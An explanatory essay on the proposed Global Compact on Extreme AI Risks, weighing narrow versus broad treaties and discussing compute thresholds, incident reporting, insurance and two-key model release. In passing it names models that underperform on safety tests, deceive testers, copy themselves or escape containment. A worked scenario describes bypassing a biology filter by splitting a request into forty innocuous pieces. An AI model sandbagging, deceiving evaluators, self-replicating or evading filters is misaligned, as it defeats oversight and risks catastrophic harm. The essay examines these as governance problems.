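# A Global Compact on extreme AI risks: narrow treaty or comprehensive AI regulation?

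## What a narrow AI treaty is and where the Global Compact came from

Governments that want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can write one agreement for the whole technology, covering privacy, biased algorithms, copyright, fraud, job losses and market concentration. Or they can write a narrower one that covers only a few possible catastrophes, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, and leaves everything else to national law.

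The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks (the Compact) is a proposal for a narrow agreement. It comes from *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report by Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The group wants states to share definitions of the worst dangers, a minimum set of safeguards and ways of responding together, through a five-part system. According to the executive summary, the group does not aim to "harmonise all aspects of AI regulation". The Compact is separate from the UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo discuss in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (2025).

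The choice between a narrow AI agreement and a broad one predates the Global Compact proposal. In November 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that dealt with advanced capabilities and extreme risks, while the UN, the OECD and the G20 worked on a much wider set of social questions. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, presents the two efforts as complementary. Governments can have both a narrow agreement and a broad one.

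### The terms

An *extreme risk* is a danger from AI whose harm could be catastrophic, cross borders and be hard or impossible to reverse. An engineered epidemic fits this definition, but bad tax advice from a chatbot does not, since the harm is small and a tax office can usually correct it. The Strategic Foresight Group counts four kinds of extreme risk. The ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, lists them as offensive cyber capabilities (together with AI in nuclear early-warning and command systems), help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control.

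Even at this stage, the list of risks varies. ICT4Peace Foundation's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026), a notice from before the launch, says the safeguards exist to prevent two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and AI that permanently escapes human control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article first published in Forbes, lists "four ultimate risks" instead. Only the longer list covers a campaign to swing elections with fabricated video.

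*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system, for example because it copies itself onto new computers faster than anyone can delete it. The ICT4Peace Foundation concedes that this is the most debated of the four dangers, but points to early signs in research, such as models that deliberately underperform during safety tests.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is far from one in 2026. Because the frontier moves, regulators need a way to identify these models, and many use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Sundeep Waslekar, the president of the Strategic Foresight Group, suggested at the launch that countries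 could agree on a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. South Korea already uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, along with a model's abilities and its effect on society.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would reach 10²⁶ in under twelve days and 10²⁷ in about four months.

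A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the number of operations a training run will use before it starts. But compute is only a proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, a model can reach the same abilities with fewer operations and fall below the threshold, so the Strategic Foresight Group proposes that states review the figure over time.

Under a *capability threshold*, a rule applies once a model shows a particular dangerous ability in tests, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a framework of this kind, in which scrutiny increases as a model's abilities cross defined levels. The weakness is that nobody knows whether a model has crossed a threshold until someone has tested it well.

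*Pre-deployment evaluation* is such testing done before a model is released. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing American agencies to design a voluntary version, in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before its public release.

All of these rules apply to the people who build AI. *Demand-side governance* instead uses safety conditions that countries impose as buyers and users. For example, a health ministry can refuse to buy any diagnostic model without a safety certificate, even if nobody in that country has ever trained a frontier model. The Strategic Foresight Group stresses this idea because it gives states with large markets, such as Brazil and South Africa, bargaining power.

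*Verification*, finally, is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. For example, an inspector might compare the chips in a data centre with the training runs its owner has declared.

### What legal form an agreement can take

The Department of Justice Canada's glossary defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a convention, covenant or protocol can be one. Political commitments are not legally binding. The most common form is the declaration, which the glossary describes as a generally non-binding text that may carry political or moral force but that states do not sign and ratify (ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty).

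In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", a line that Greminger (2026) quoted with approval in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*. The declaration is not legally binding, though a government that ignores it may lose some standing with the others.

A *framework convention* is a treaty that states build in stages. According to the *framework convention* entry on InforMEA, a portal about environmental treaties, the convention supplies general provisions and a structure for making decisions, and later agreements, usually called protocols, supply the details. Another entry in InforMEA's glossary explains that each protocol is a separate treaty, and a state that has joined the convention has no further obligations until it signs and ratifies the protocol.

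In the textbook example, the UN climate convention came into force in 1994 with general aims and institutions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 kept those aims and added binding emission targets for a group of mostly industrialised countries. GreenFacts notes that the protocol's commitments bound only convention members that had also joined it.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* is a similar proposal for AI. It includes a protocol on safety and security that would prohibit the development of AI posing an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures are available. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, with the aim of eventually applying it everywhere. This design would make the narrow agreement part of a broad one, so the choice between them would become a question of which to negotiate first.

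The Compact's executive summary does not name its legal form, and neither do the accounts that the co-hosts and journalists published around the launch. The hints about its form conflict. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the fullest of the press accounts, calls two of the five parts an "accord" and a "protocol". These sound like treaty terms, although under the Canadian definition a document's name does not determine whether it is a treaty. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), another co-host, called the proposal "a rather light form of regulation", which sounds more like a political commitment.

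The Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group unveils AI report* lists mandatory reporting of serious incidents within about 72 hours among the report's recommendations. This does not establish whether the Compact would bind governments, because national laws could require companies to report even if governments had made no enforceable promises to one another.

Whether the Compact is a treaty would depend on what states wrote into the text. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on the development of international law, is drafting guidance on non-binding agreements between states. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented five draft conclusions in June 2026 as chair of the commission's drafting committee. According to a concept note from the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), the earlier proposals behind that work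 addressed how to tell a treaty from a non-binding agreement, including whether the states had expressly indicated their intent. A sentence in the Compact stating that intent could therefore do much to settle its status. "Narrow treaty" is a convenient name for the general idea, but it should not be taken as a description of what the Strategic Foresight Group has drafted.

### Scope, depth and participation

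Besides legal form, negotiators have to decide an agreement's scope and depth. *Scope* is the range of subjects it covers, which could be loss of control alone or loss of control plus privacy and copyright. *Depth* is how much it requires states to do that they would not have done anyway. A duty to test models has depth for a government that had no plans to require testing, but not for one whose law already requires it.

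*Participation* refers to which states join, and whether the most important ones are among them. For advanced AI, those are the United States and China, and a hundred other signatories would not make up for their absence. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain should use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and accepts that the effort needs both countries.

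Negotiators tend to trade breadth, depth and participation against one another. Each added subject gives some government a new reason to stay out or to weaken the text until it can accept every chapter. Deep obligations have a similar effect, since they are hardest on the states that would have to change most. One way to handle this is a convention with a protocol, which lets states that want only the general aims join the convention alone while willing states also take on the protocol's further obligations.

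A wider agreement can sometimes attract more members than a narrow one because it gives countries more to exchange. According to the GCSP article, India and many countries of the Global South care most about who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. An agreement about catastrophes alone might offer them little, but adding access could bring them in.

The Compact's sponsors are betting that a narrow scope will persuade states to join. Greminger told the launch audience that "the bar for cooperation can be rather low", because rivals who fear the same thing may need no other common ground. The difficulty is how much the treaty would require of them. According to GCSP's event announcement, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), the Strategic Foresight Group examines what states are already doing rather than what they should do, and finds the United States, China, the European Union,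 India and others converging on the same safeguards.

If that is right, an agreement that merely wrote those safeguards down could win every signature and change very little. It would gain depth only where it went beyond present practice. The American arrangement for testing is voluntary, for instance, and the executive order behind it rejects mandatory licensing. A Compact that made testing compulsory would alter what the United States does, and would be that much harder for an American government to sign. (A shallow agreement could still have some use, if only in making it harder for a later government to drop a safeguard quietly.)

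### From nuclear talks to an AI proposal

The people behind the Compact came to AI through work on nuclear war. Waslekar, Ilmas Futehally and Shrikant Menjoge founded the Strategic Foresight Group in 2002, and its first reports were on the futures of Pakistan and India. It later studied terrorism, the costs of conflict and disputes over shared rivers. The group says it worked with member states to convene the UN Security Council's first meeting on water, peace and security, in November 2016.

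From January 2022 to December 2024, the group and the GCSP co-chaired a dialogue on reducing nuclear risk between experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call such talks "track two", meaning they are unofficial and participants cannot commit their governments to anything. The experts met in person during the war in Ukraine. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported the dialogue, with further help from the Swiss foreign ministry and Normandie pour la Paix, a peace initiative in Normandy.

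The group's work on AI also began with nuclear risk. *Existential Risks*, Strategic Foresight Group's short account of its work, raises the concern that AI in the decision-support systems of nuclear weapons could start a war through malfunction or misuse. The group and the Future of Life Institute published a joint framework for the responsible use of AI in the nuclear domain. In January 2025, just after the five-power dialogue ended, the two organisations began their own process on the extreme risks of AI. It aimed for convergence between countries with substantial AI capabilities, and it opened with a workshop of senior experts and government leaders at UNESCO in Paris.

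The Future of Life Institute, a partner in the project, describes its mission as reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies. It was already convinced that such risks deserve priority, which is a reason to look for assessments from other sources but not an argument against the proposal.

Waslekar was the principal author of the report that followed. Judging by its table of contents, the report devotes about 27 pages to rules for developers, 24 to demand-side measures and nine to the Compact itself. Nine pages is the length of an outline, far short of a draft treaty that governments could negotiate line by line.

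The launch took place in Geneva on 6 July 2026, while the UN was holding a large AI summit in the city. The co-hosts were the Strategic Foresight Group, the GCSP, the ICT4Peace Foundation and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies. Leaders of the Inter-Parliamentary Union and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons spoke, as did Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI governance organisation. Representatives of African governments and the heads of several humanitarian and civil society bodies offered their support. The announced speakers included no American or Chinese government officials and nobody from a company that builds frontier models.

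Much of the praise since then has come from the co-hosts. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) made the case for the Compact again in August, presenting it as a light framework in place of "heavy-handed regulation". His own centre, GCSP, was more careful, and its notice *The essential convergence* (2026) has a disclaimer that the report's views are those of its authors and not necessarily the centre's.

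The proposal joined a debate that already had several sides. The Strategic Foresight Group and its allies want states to agree only on extreme risks, because they think those are the dangers on which rivals can cooperate. Supporters of broad rules want an agreement that also covers the harms AI does now. Some of their suspicion of a narrow treaty appears in Kayser-Bril (2026). *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses large AI companies of using talk of future dangers to fend off regulation. Advocates of a halt think safeguards on ever stronger models are not enough, and Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that bars all developers from exceeding a compute threshold. Opponents of any global agreement want governments to keep control of their own AI policy. The American delegate Michael Kratsios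 took this position when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as reported in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

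## What the Global Compact would require

The Compact would cover several categories of danger set out by the Strategic Foresight Group. Cyber attack includes models that find unknown software flaws and carry out multi-stage attacks on their own. In nuclear command systems, the fear is that faster machines leave leaders less time to recognise a false alarm. On biological and chemical weapons, the group points to evidence that non-experts using advanced models can write laboratory protocols close to expert quality. Mass manipulation means coordinated influence campaigns that could weaken elections and social trust. Under loss of control, the ICT4Peace Foundation lists four abilities from the group's analysis: a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources on its own, deceive testers, and improve itself unsupervised.

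The group treats the four dangers together, even though a hacked power grid and a self-copying model have little in common technically. Its reason is that all four cross borders easily, escalate quickly through connected systems and spread from one sector to the next, so a lapse in one country can hurt all the others.

The Compact's prohibitions would be much narrower than its scope. Its safeguards address only the two "ultimate dangers" in the ICT4Peace Foundation's notice (AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and AI that permanently escapes human control), which leaves out manipulation. A state could therefore comply with every prohibition and still build a system that sends masses of personalised propaganda to voters in a neighbour's election. The safeguards also leave out most cyber attacks. An AI that shuts down hospitals is not a weapon of mass destruction in the usual sense,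 though one that helps an intruder take over a nuclear command network might count as enabling the use of such a weapon. These omissions may make governments more willing to sign, since they run influence campaigns and cyber operations of their own and would hesitate to ban the tools.

The Strategic Foresight Group's executive summary sets out four principles to guide the drafting. The first is to protect humanity and human dignity. The second is technical neutrality, which means applying safeguards across technical methods rather than to specific tools. The third is that national systems should be able to exchange information and align their risk classifications. The fourth is that countries should cooperate on prevention, reporting and crises. The summary also lists proportionality, scientific integrity and shared responsibility. Most of this would be uncontroversial among negotiators,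 but technical neutrality fits poorly with a threshold based on training compute, because a developer can also make a model more capable by other means, such as giving it more time to reason when it answers.

### The five parts

The group wants five institutional parts that work as one system, through shared definitions and compatible standards.

An international accord would define unacceptable AI. Founding Fuel describes the accord as covering unacceptable uses, but both examples it quotes are kinds of system. A ban on uses would let a laboratory build and keep a model that can design a pathogen, as long as nobody used it to do so, while a ban on systems would prohibit training the model at all. The word "enable" would also need a minimum threshold, since even a chemistry textbook enables a chemical weapon to some small degree. Negotiators could measure how much further a novice gets with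 the model than with a search engine, but they would still have to decide how much help to allow.

Loss of control is harder to test for, because a successful demonstration could be the catastrophe itself. The group would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Its precedent is the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic test, in 1945, might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists concluded that the chance was vanishingly small. For AI, the group asks whether anyone can show with confidence that "dangerous dynamics decay faster than they propagate", rather than trying to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

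This standard resembles the threshold at which an epidemic grows. Suppose a model escapes, and each copy makes on average half a further copy before somebody deletes it. The expected total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., or two copies. At 0.9 further copies each, the total is ten. Above one, the expected number keeps growing until conditions change. A developer would have to show that its model stays below one, which depends not only on the model but also on how many computers are poorly secured and how fast their owners react. The accounts of the accord do not specify who would judge the evidence.

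The Global Extreme AI Risk Protocol would provide common standards for identifying and managing the risks. Governments would agree on which models to examine (Waslekar's compute band is one way to choose them). Developers would test those models before release and protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The common tests do not exist yet. Waslekar told the launch audience that all countries prefer evaluation before deployment but "need to explore common standards" for it. The GCSP article predicts that governments will keep some evaluations secret and scientists will standardise others for open use across countries.

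A testing standard also needs a pass mark and a consequence for failure, which the accounts of the protocol do not specify. A developer whose model fails might have to add a filter, restrict customers' access, retrain the model or delete it, and these burdens differ greatly. A company can also use a new model internally for months before it sells access, so a test just before release may come too late for a danger such as self-replication, which could begin on the company's own computers.

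The International AI Incident Reporting Exchange would gather information about what goes wrong. According to Founding Fuel, it would cover near misses, safety failures, incidents in high-risk systems, newly found vulnerabilities and the results of red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The GCSP article has a graver list, which it pairs with a deadline of about 72 hours:

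- theft of a model's weights
- autonomous cyber attacks that cause harm
- failure of biological safeguards
- deception that gets past safety measures
- behaviour outside intended limits
- significant loss of control

At the launch, Waslekar said countries could agree on keeping "a register of dangerous incidents", which is more modest than the mandatory duty described in the Free Press Journal.

One deadline would not suit both lists. A red team may find a dozen weaknesses in a week, and a company that had to report each one within three days would have a reason to look less hard. Keeping the 72-hour deadline for the graver events and letting companies report the rest in periodic batches would make more sense. The Compact would also need to specify whether the 72 hours run from the event, its discovery or its confirmation, because thieves might copy a model's weights in March and the company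 might not notice until June. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks require a government to notify it within 24 hours of assessing an event.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, sets out seven choices in designing such a system. They are its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to real harm, how reporting is enforced, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The Compact specifies the types of incident and addresses closeness to harm by including near misses, but it leaves most of the other choices open.

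Choosing who receives the reports may be the hardest of these decisions. A report explaining how someone defeated a biological safeguard also shows readers how to do it again. A company might trust its own government with the details, but that government would have good reason not to pass all of them to a rival. Governments might end up exchanging only summaries that are safe to share but too vague to act on.

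Somebody also has to check what companies report. At an event on AI agents that had escaped containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by an ability to investigate. The accounts of the exchange mention no investigators. Without them, the exchange would depend on what companies' lawyers agree to disclose. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of their own negligence.

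The Multilateral AI Risk Insurance Facility would use financial incentives to change how developers behave. The group expects insurers to demand rigorous safety standards before they cover a high-risk system. It also says importing countries could require insurance, so a state might refuse any model whose developer is uninsured. It is unclear whether the facility would sell policies, back private insurers or pool governments' money, and whether it would pay developers, states or victims.

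Under the two-key launch system, both the developer and an independent oversight mechanism would have to approve the release of "the most dangerous scientific models". The name refers to missile control, where two officers must each turn a key. A model built to design proteins would presumably count as scientific, but a general-purpose chatbot that is excellent at virology might not, although far more people would have access to it.

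### One model, from training to incident

Suppose a company in South Korea plans to build a model that designs proteins for new medicines. The Compact's published outline does not specify the order of events, so the order below is one plausible reading.

Before training starts, the company estimates the compute it will use, finds that the model will fall under the protocol, and tells its government. The accord already applies at this stage, so if the company has reason to think the finished model would give real help with a biological weapon, it must change the plan or stop.

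After training ends in January, the company runs the protocol's tests. Volunteers without expertise try to plan the production of a harmless stand-in for a toxin, half of them using the model. Those with the model do much better. The company adds a filter that blocks requests resembling those for known toxins, repeats the test, and finds little difference between the groups.

The company then takes the results to the insurance facility, which offers cover on condition that the weights stay in a secured data centre and the company pays the first part of any loss itself. The company then approves the model's release. The oversight body reads the file, runs its own tests, and agrees that hospitals and universities may use the model through the company's servers, but it refuses to let the company publish the weights. Brazil's health ministry buys access and accepts the protocol's certificate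 instead of repeating the tests.

Suppose that at nine on a Monday, a security engineer discovers that a user got past the filter by splitting a forbidden request into forty innocent-looking pieces. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, the company has until nine on Thursday to report. Its government passes the report to the exchange. Brazil suspends access while the company repairs the filter. Other developers try the same method on their own models, and two find that it works. The protocol's scientists add split requests to the standard test, and the insurance facility charges more for models that rely on that kind of filter.

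The system works this well only if its parts use the same definitions. If the exchange counts the September event as a failed safeguard but the insurance contract covers only physical harm, the company has to report it and gets no help with the cost. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which events count as an insurable "AI incident". The parts can also work against each other, because a company that knows a report will raise its premium has a reason to call the event a glitch. Trout and colleagues want American regulators to require disclosure of severe incidents and to keep a separate voluntary, anonymised database for other cases, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. The Compact could divide its reporting the same way.

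If the oversight body had allowed the company to publish the weights, thousands of people might have copies by September, and they could remove a filter from a model running on their own machines. The exchange could warn everyone about the flaw, but nobody could recall the model.

### Insuring a loss with no history and no limit

The case for the insurance facility rests on what insurers do in other industries. According to LawAI, insurers act as private regulators out of self-interest. Lower risks let them attract customers with lower premiums, and once they have sold a policy, they keep the money they would have paid in claims for any accident they prevent. This is why car insurers offer safety training and install devices that monitor driving.

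Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, weighs the two effects and finds that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's efforts at prevention outweigh the carelessness that its cover creates. The best prospects are catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, since customers do little to punish those. Trout recommends a compulsory scheme for frontier developers that covers catastrophic risks only, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. That narrow coverage fits the Compact well. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though the company did not fund this study.)

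Insurers, however, are starting to exclude AI damage from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, cites a news report that American state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. According to Econofact, the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy enough insurance to cover its possible litigation costs. Those costs would come from ordinary lawsuits and would be far smaller than the cost of an engineered epidemic. If the Compact required insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban release, even if governments had not intended to.

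One problem for insurers is the lack of historical data. Car insurers can draw on records of millions of crashes, but nobody has a record of AI-assisted epidemics. Suppose an epidemic would cost $10 trillion. If a given model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, a fair premium is $1 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the premium is $10 billion. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten, and there are no past losses to show who is right.

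Trout and colleagues accept that conventional statistics will fail, partly because the technology changes so fast. By their figures, the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They suggest using test results instead of loss records, much as cyber insurers hire people to attack a client's network. Test scores could plausibly predict routine failures such as leaked data. They are a weaker guide to events that have never occurred, and nobody can check the conversion from a test score to a probability of catastrophe. According to the online magazine AI Frontiers, some writers doubt insurers can ever price the risks of frontier AI, because cyber insurance is still immature after two decades.

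The other problem is the lack of an upper limit, which can make a premium impossible to calculate even when the probabilities are known. In a hypothetical risk, a $1 billion loss has a 1 in 100 chance each year, a $10 billion loss a 1 in 1,000 chance, a $100 billion loss a 1 in 10,000 chance, and so on. Each size of loss adds $10 million to the expected annual cost, so the total has no limit. If the insurer's payment is capped at $10 billion, the two smaller losses still add $10 million each, but the $100 billion loss adds only $1 million and the next one $100,000, and the total comes to about $21 million. A cap therefore lets insurers sell cover for a risk they otherwise couldn't price, but the victims or the state must bear the rest of the loss.

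Nuclear power works this way in the United States. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers anything beyond that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the same arrangement as a cap on liability, set at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Commercial insurers have therefore never had to price the full losses from the worst possible meltdown.

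Trout and colleagues credit the scheme with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market and with making every operator pay for the failures of others. Sharing costs this way gives companies a reason to police one another, which would be useful among AI developers too. The government's part of the scheme did less for safety. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power output, so an operator saved nothing by running the plant more carefully.

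Nuclear insurance cover is also small compared with the losses that the dangers in the Compact could cause. Trout and colleagues estimate that direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone exceeded $10 trillion. The two private layers of nuclear cover total about $13.5 billion, or about 0.14% of $10 trillion. Even their optimistic forecast for AI insurance, which depends on the whole industry coordinating, is for policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030.

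Catastrophe bonds could supplement insurance. An investor puts up money in advance, earns a high return, and loses the money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could cover what ordinary insurers cannot and push laboratories towards tougher standards. But a bond needs a trigger that everyone can observe, such as wind speed for a hurricane bond, and AI has no accepted equivalent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that an outage at a model provider, or the withdrawal of a model, may be a poor measure of policyholders' losses. Even in cyber insurance, bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of the cover, according to figures in Trout and colleagues.

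The remaining option is a government backstop, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* ranks highest for capacity. It ranks lowest for near-term political prospects because no large AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to build one. A badly designed backstop could make matters worse. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance backstop, created after the September 2001 attacks, as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

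A multilateral backstop would be harder to arrange than a national one. The Price-Anderson Act has one treasury and one legal system behind it. The Compact would need governments to agree on who pays when a model trained by an American company, running on servers in the Emirates, helps someone cause an outbreak in Kenya. If the treasury of the developer's country pays, American and Chinese taxpayers carry most of the risk. If all members pay, countries with no frontier developers subsidise those that have them. The second arrangement would be an odd offer to states whose support the Strategic Foresight Group hopes to win by giving them more bargaining power.

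Trout's 2024 paper concedes that governments, like companies, cannot pay for an existential catastrophe, which might leave nobody to compensate. It still proposes that developers above a compute threshold pay the state a compulsory premium for each training run. The premium would be based on a survey of experts that rewards honest answers, and the state would spend the money on safety research. This makes the scheme closer to a pollution tax than to insurance. A developer would pay less by making a safer model, provided the experts could tell which models are safer.

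The facility could therefore cover a limited part of the losses from a serious cyber or biological incident, pay victims quickly, and give developers a financial reason to pass tests. It could not compensate for either of the two ultimate dangers, so for those the Compact would have to rely on preventing the model from being released or created.

### Who holds the second key

Under the two-key rule, both key holders must approve a release, so a company formally could not overrule the oversight body. The developer's key adds little, though, because a company that applies for release has already decided in favour. Its approval is a second check only if the key belongs to someone who can refuse the management, such as a safety officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

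The value of the oversight body's key depends on where its evidence comes from. Suppose the company and the overseer each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only one in a hundred. If the overseer relies on the company's test report, it repeats the company's mistakes, and the share that both miss rises back towards one in ten. To judge independently, the overseer needs staff who can run their own tests, computers to run them on, and deep access to the model. Companies would resist giving that access in order to protect trade secrets.

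Founding Fuel's account refers to "independent oversight mechanisms", in the plural, which could mean one in each country. The Strategic Foresight Group has ruled out a centralised global regulator, so national bodies would most likely hold the key. But a government that wants its own companies to win can appoint a lenient overseer, replace a strict one, or change the law, and its military may want the model for itself. A national key would restrain the company but not the state, unless the Compact made other countries' acceptance of the model depend on how the overseer behaved.

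An international panel would be harder for any one government to pressure. It would also be a form of international licensing, and the American executive order of June 2026 rejects mandatory licensing even within the United States. If a government allowed a release that the panel had refused, the panel could perhaps do little more than announce the breach. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* addresses this problem more directly. Its proposed safety protocol could have a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a mechanism for settling disputes. That structure is heavier than the Compact's sponsors want, but it would give a government that disagreed with a refusal a way to contest it.

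A compromise would let each importing country decide which models to allow in its own market. Brazil could refuse a model that South Korea had approved, and neither would need permission from a world body. This works for models that run on a company's servers, because the company can block users by country. It fails for models with published weights, because once any one country allows a company to put the weights online, people in Brazil and everywhere else can download them.

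Governments will probably also demand an emergency override. During an outbreak, a health minister might want a vaccine-design model released before the overseer has finished testing it. The Compact could allow this if the government gives written reasons and notifies the other members, who could then at least see whether it overrides habitually. The Compact would also need a rule for when the second key-holder doesn't answer. If 30 days of silence counts as approval, models could be released without review because the second key-holder's office is small and overworked, but if silence counts as refusal, a government could hold up a foreign competitor's medicine model indefinitely without having to say that it is dangerous.

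## The case for limiting a treaty to extreme risks

The Compact's system of tests, reports and second keys would be hard to run even for a handful of dangers, which is one reason its supporters don't want it to cover copyright and job losses too. They have several other reasons, which rest on different premises. A government could therefore accept that some disasters leave no second chance and still doubt that China and the United States would agree on how to prevent them.

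### Failures that allow no second try

Most safety rules follow accidents. Founding Fuel points to aviation, finance and medicine, which became safer because people studied what had gone wrong. Regulators can work this way only if society survives the failure and somebody can find the cause. An engineered epidemic might kill millions before any government wrote a new rule, and a model that nobody can switch off might not leave time to write one. Supporters of a narrow treaty conclude that safeguards against such dangers have to be in place before the first failure.

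Supporters of a narrow treaty argue that states need common rules only where a failed experiment would do too much harm. On other issues, each country can try its own laws. If Brazil passes a bad law on AI and copyright, its writers and courts will notice, its congress can amend the law, and Argentina can avoid the mistake. Thirty countries with different privacy laws can compare the results, which they couldn't do under a single global law.

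Learning from failure also requires that the harm affect someone who can fix the problem. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts placed primary responsibility for AI risks on the developers of general-purpose models and on bodies such as regulators, but judged users and the public most vulnerable. A developer may therefore feel little of the damage it causes. But this is also true of ordinary harms, so it is a stronger argument for regulation in general than for a narrow treaty.

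The argument that some failures are irreversible supports only part of the Compact. A cyber attack that closes a port for a week is expensive, but engineers can study it and repair the flaw. The Compact's incident exchange likewise relies on developers being able to learn from near misses. Of the dangers the Compact lists, only loss of control and the worst epidemics clearly fall outside the usual process of learning from accidents and correcting mistakes, so the others need a different justification.

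### Showing that failures die out

No one can work out the odds of an unprecedented disaster from past cases, so the Strategic Foresight Group would prefer developers to show that dangerous dynamics die out faster than they spread. A formula from epidemiology makes this test more precise, though the group's own calculations may take a different form.

Suppose each failure causes an average of R further failures, and T is the expected total number of failures, including the first. The first failure starts an average of R new chains, each with the same expected total as the original, so T = 1 + R × T. When R is below 1, this gives T = 1/(1 − R). The expected total is 100 when R is 0.99 and infinite when R is 1 or more.

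When R is close to one, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the expected total number of copies. Suppose testers estimate R for an escaped model at 0.9 but could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. The expected total could then be anywhere from five copies to unlimited. With an estimate of 0.5 and the same margin of error, it would be between about 1.7 and 2.5. A developer would therefore have to show that R is well below one.

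A clean record does not show that R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is below one, because many chains die out by luck even when R is above one. If R is 1.2 and further failures occur independently (in a Poisson distribution), about 69 per cent of chains end on their own. Three harmless escapes in a row would then happen about a third of the time. Regulators might well conclude from those three that escapes are harmless, but the fourth could still spread without limit.

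The test is attractive because a regulator does not have to estimate the chance of human extinction. It can ask about things that engineers might be able to measure, such as how many poorly secured computers a model could reach and how quickly their owners would delete it. But the test applies only to dangers that spread. A nerve agent that a terrorist made with a model's help would have an R of zero and could still kill thousands. R can also change after the tests, for example if an escaped model finds a new software flaw.

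The biggest difficulty may be passing the test. Arthur Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a very capable model will do. A government that applied the test literally might have to refuse every new frontier model, which is closer to a halt than to the light regulation the Compact's sponsors describe.

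### Losses that every state shares

Supporters also argue that rivals can agree on extreme risks because a catastrophe would hurt them all. A pathogen that escapes in one country will spread to the others, and a model outside human control would be no more useful to the government that funded it than to anyone else. GCSP's article argues that almost no government disputes the biological danger. It also reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a protocol with Beijing to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

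Greminger argues that the present climate is not too hostile for new treaties, since states with very different world views recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty to protect the oceans. Those examples show that agreement is possible, but they are weaker evidence about AI because neither treaty required rivals to slow down a technology they were racing to build.

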